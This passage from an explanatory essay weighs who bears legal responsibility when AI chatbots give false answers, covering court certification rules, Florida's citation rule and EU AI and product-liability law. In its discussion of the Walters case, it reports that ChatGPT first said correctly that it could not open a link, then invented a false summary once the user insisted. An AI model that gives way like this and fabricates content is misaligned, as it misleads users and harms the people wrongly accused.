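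Some judges have added their own requirements. In May 2023, shortly before the *Mata* hearing, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in a filing or that a person had checked its output against a traditional source. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, proposed a similar rule that November but dropped it in 2024. Judges who oppose such rules can point out that Rule 11, on which Castel based the lawyer's gatekeeping role, already requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry.

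Florida went further in late May 2026, when its Supreme Court required anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. Under a general duty of reasonable inquiry, a lawyer could argue that trusting a well-known research product was reasonable. Florida's rule leaves less room for that argument because it specifies what filers must verify, whether or not they used AI.

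The change may matter more to people without lawyers, because professional ethics rules don't bind them. But many of them will struggle to judge whether a case supports their point, and the rule works only if people know about it. Florida's courts could test whether it helps by checking the citations in a random sample of filings from before and after it took effect.

### What European law says about warnings

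Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

A developer might try to satisfy that last requirement with a warning or a training course, though the trained physicians in Qazi's study still did worse with flawed advice. Under Article 9 of the Act, a notice can't replace a feasible change to the product. Developers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.

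These rules cover software intended to help judges research and apply the law, and software used in a similar way in arbitration, both of which count as high-risk. They generally don't cover a lawyer's chatbot or an airline's. For an ordinary customer-service bot, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with AI, which would have helped Cursor's customers but not Moffatt.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the courts and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month. No one will be able to tell for some time whether Article 14 reduces overreliance.

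The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is firmer about warnings. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software, without proof of negligence. Its preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make because they aren't concentrating, which comes close to describing overreliance. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it will apply to products sold after that date.

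However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt, Walters or a client whose lawyer cited fake cases. It could cover a patient who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice.

Even that patient might face an obstacle, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's false answer is also just information. The patient could reply that the software generated the answer, so the defect lies in the software. National courts will have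 to choose between these arguments. They can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, so a patient who ignored a clear warning might receive less.

### Should users check, or should companies prevent the error?

One view is that the user is responsible, because they are in the best position to check the answer and were told to do so. The user knows what the answer is for and how much depends on it, while a developer doesn't know whether someone asking about bankruptcy law is writing a novel or a court filing. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* also said that it is not technically feasible to check the accuracy of every answer as the model writes it. If developers had to pay for every false answer, they might withdraw useful products or make them refuse most questions, and users would have less reason to be careful. Cason's ruling gives this view some support, since the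 warnings were among her reasons, as a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, notes.

This argument is strongest for lawyers. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, and a competent lawyer should read the case anyway. Clients pay lawyers to take that care, and judges rely on it. The argument is much weaker for someone like Moffatt, who had asked the airline about its own policy, or for a litigant who can find a ruling but not understand it.

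Defenders of the first view need evidence that people who receive a warning can check the output with reasonable effort, and that enough of them do. The ability to check is easy to show for fabricated citations and harder to show for misrepresented ones. As for whether enough people check, Kim's participants usually did not look up even the answers that came with a first-person hedge. Defenders could reply that those participants had nothing at stake, whereas a lawyer risks a fine or a suspension. But hundreds of lawyers have filed invented material despite that risk.

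The opposing view is that a company that foresees a human mistake should design its product to prevent it, just as a factory puts a guard on a saw because even trained workers get distracted. American product law applies a similar principle to physical injuries. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design should not rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

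OpenAI's own card supports this argument, because in it the company predicted that people would trust GPT-4 too much and might pay less attention to its hedges over time. A company that expects users to disregard its cautions can't easily rely on them as its main defence. Walters made a similar complaint about disclaimers, and Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that the story may not be true.

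Walters's comparison also draws attention to people who never saw a warning. A user can accept the risk of a wrong answer only for themselves. Riehl agreed to OpenAI's terms, but Walters was the one accused of embezzlement. A judge who receives a filing that cites a fake case is in the same position, and so would be a tenant turned away by a landlord who trusted New York's chatbot.

The second view needs evidence of a better design available at the time that would have prevented the error without making the product much less useful. The chat log in *Walters* suggests one. ChatGPT first told Riehl, correctly, that it could not open the link, and produced the false summary only after he insisted. A model that kept to its first answer would have avoided the error. But Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI could have trained GPT-3.5 to do this reliably in May 2023.

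Such evidence is easier to find now. Chatbots can search legal databases, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows that a developer can make a model guess far less often. A court would still have to weigh the drawbacks, because Argon also answered fewer questions correctly than rivals that attempted more answers, and Buçinca's slower designs seem to have made people reject more good advice.

The two views conflict less in cases involving lawyers, because a court can punish a lawyer for failing to check a citation without finding the developer blameless. They conflict directly when the person harmed is a customer or member of the public who had no practical way to check. If the warning is enough to protect the company in such a case, the injured person bears the loss.
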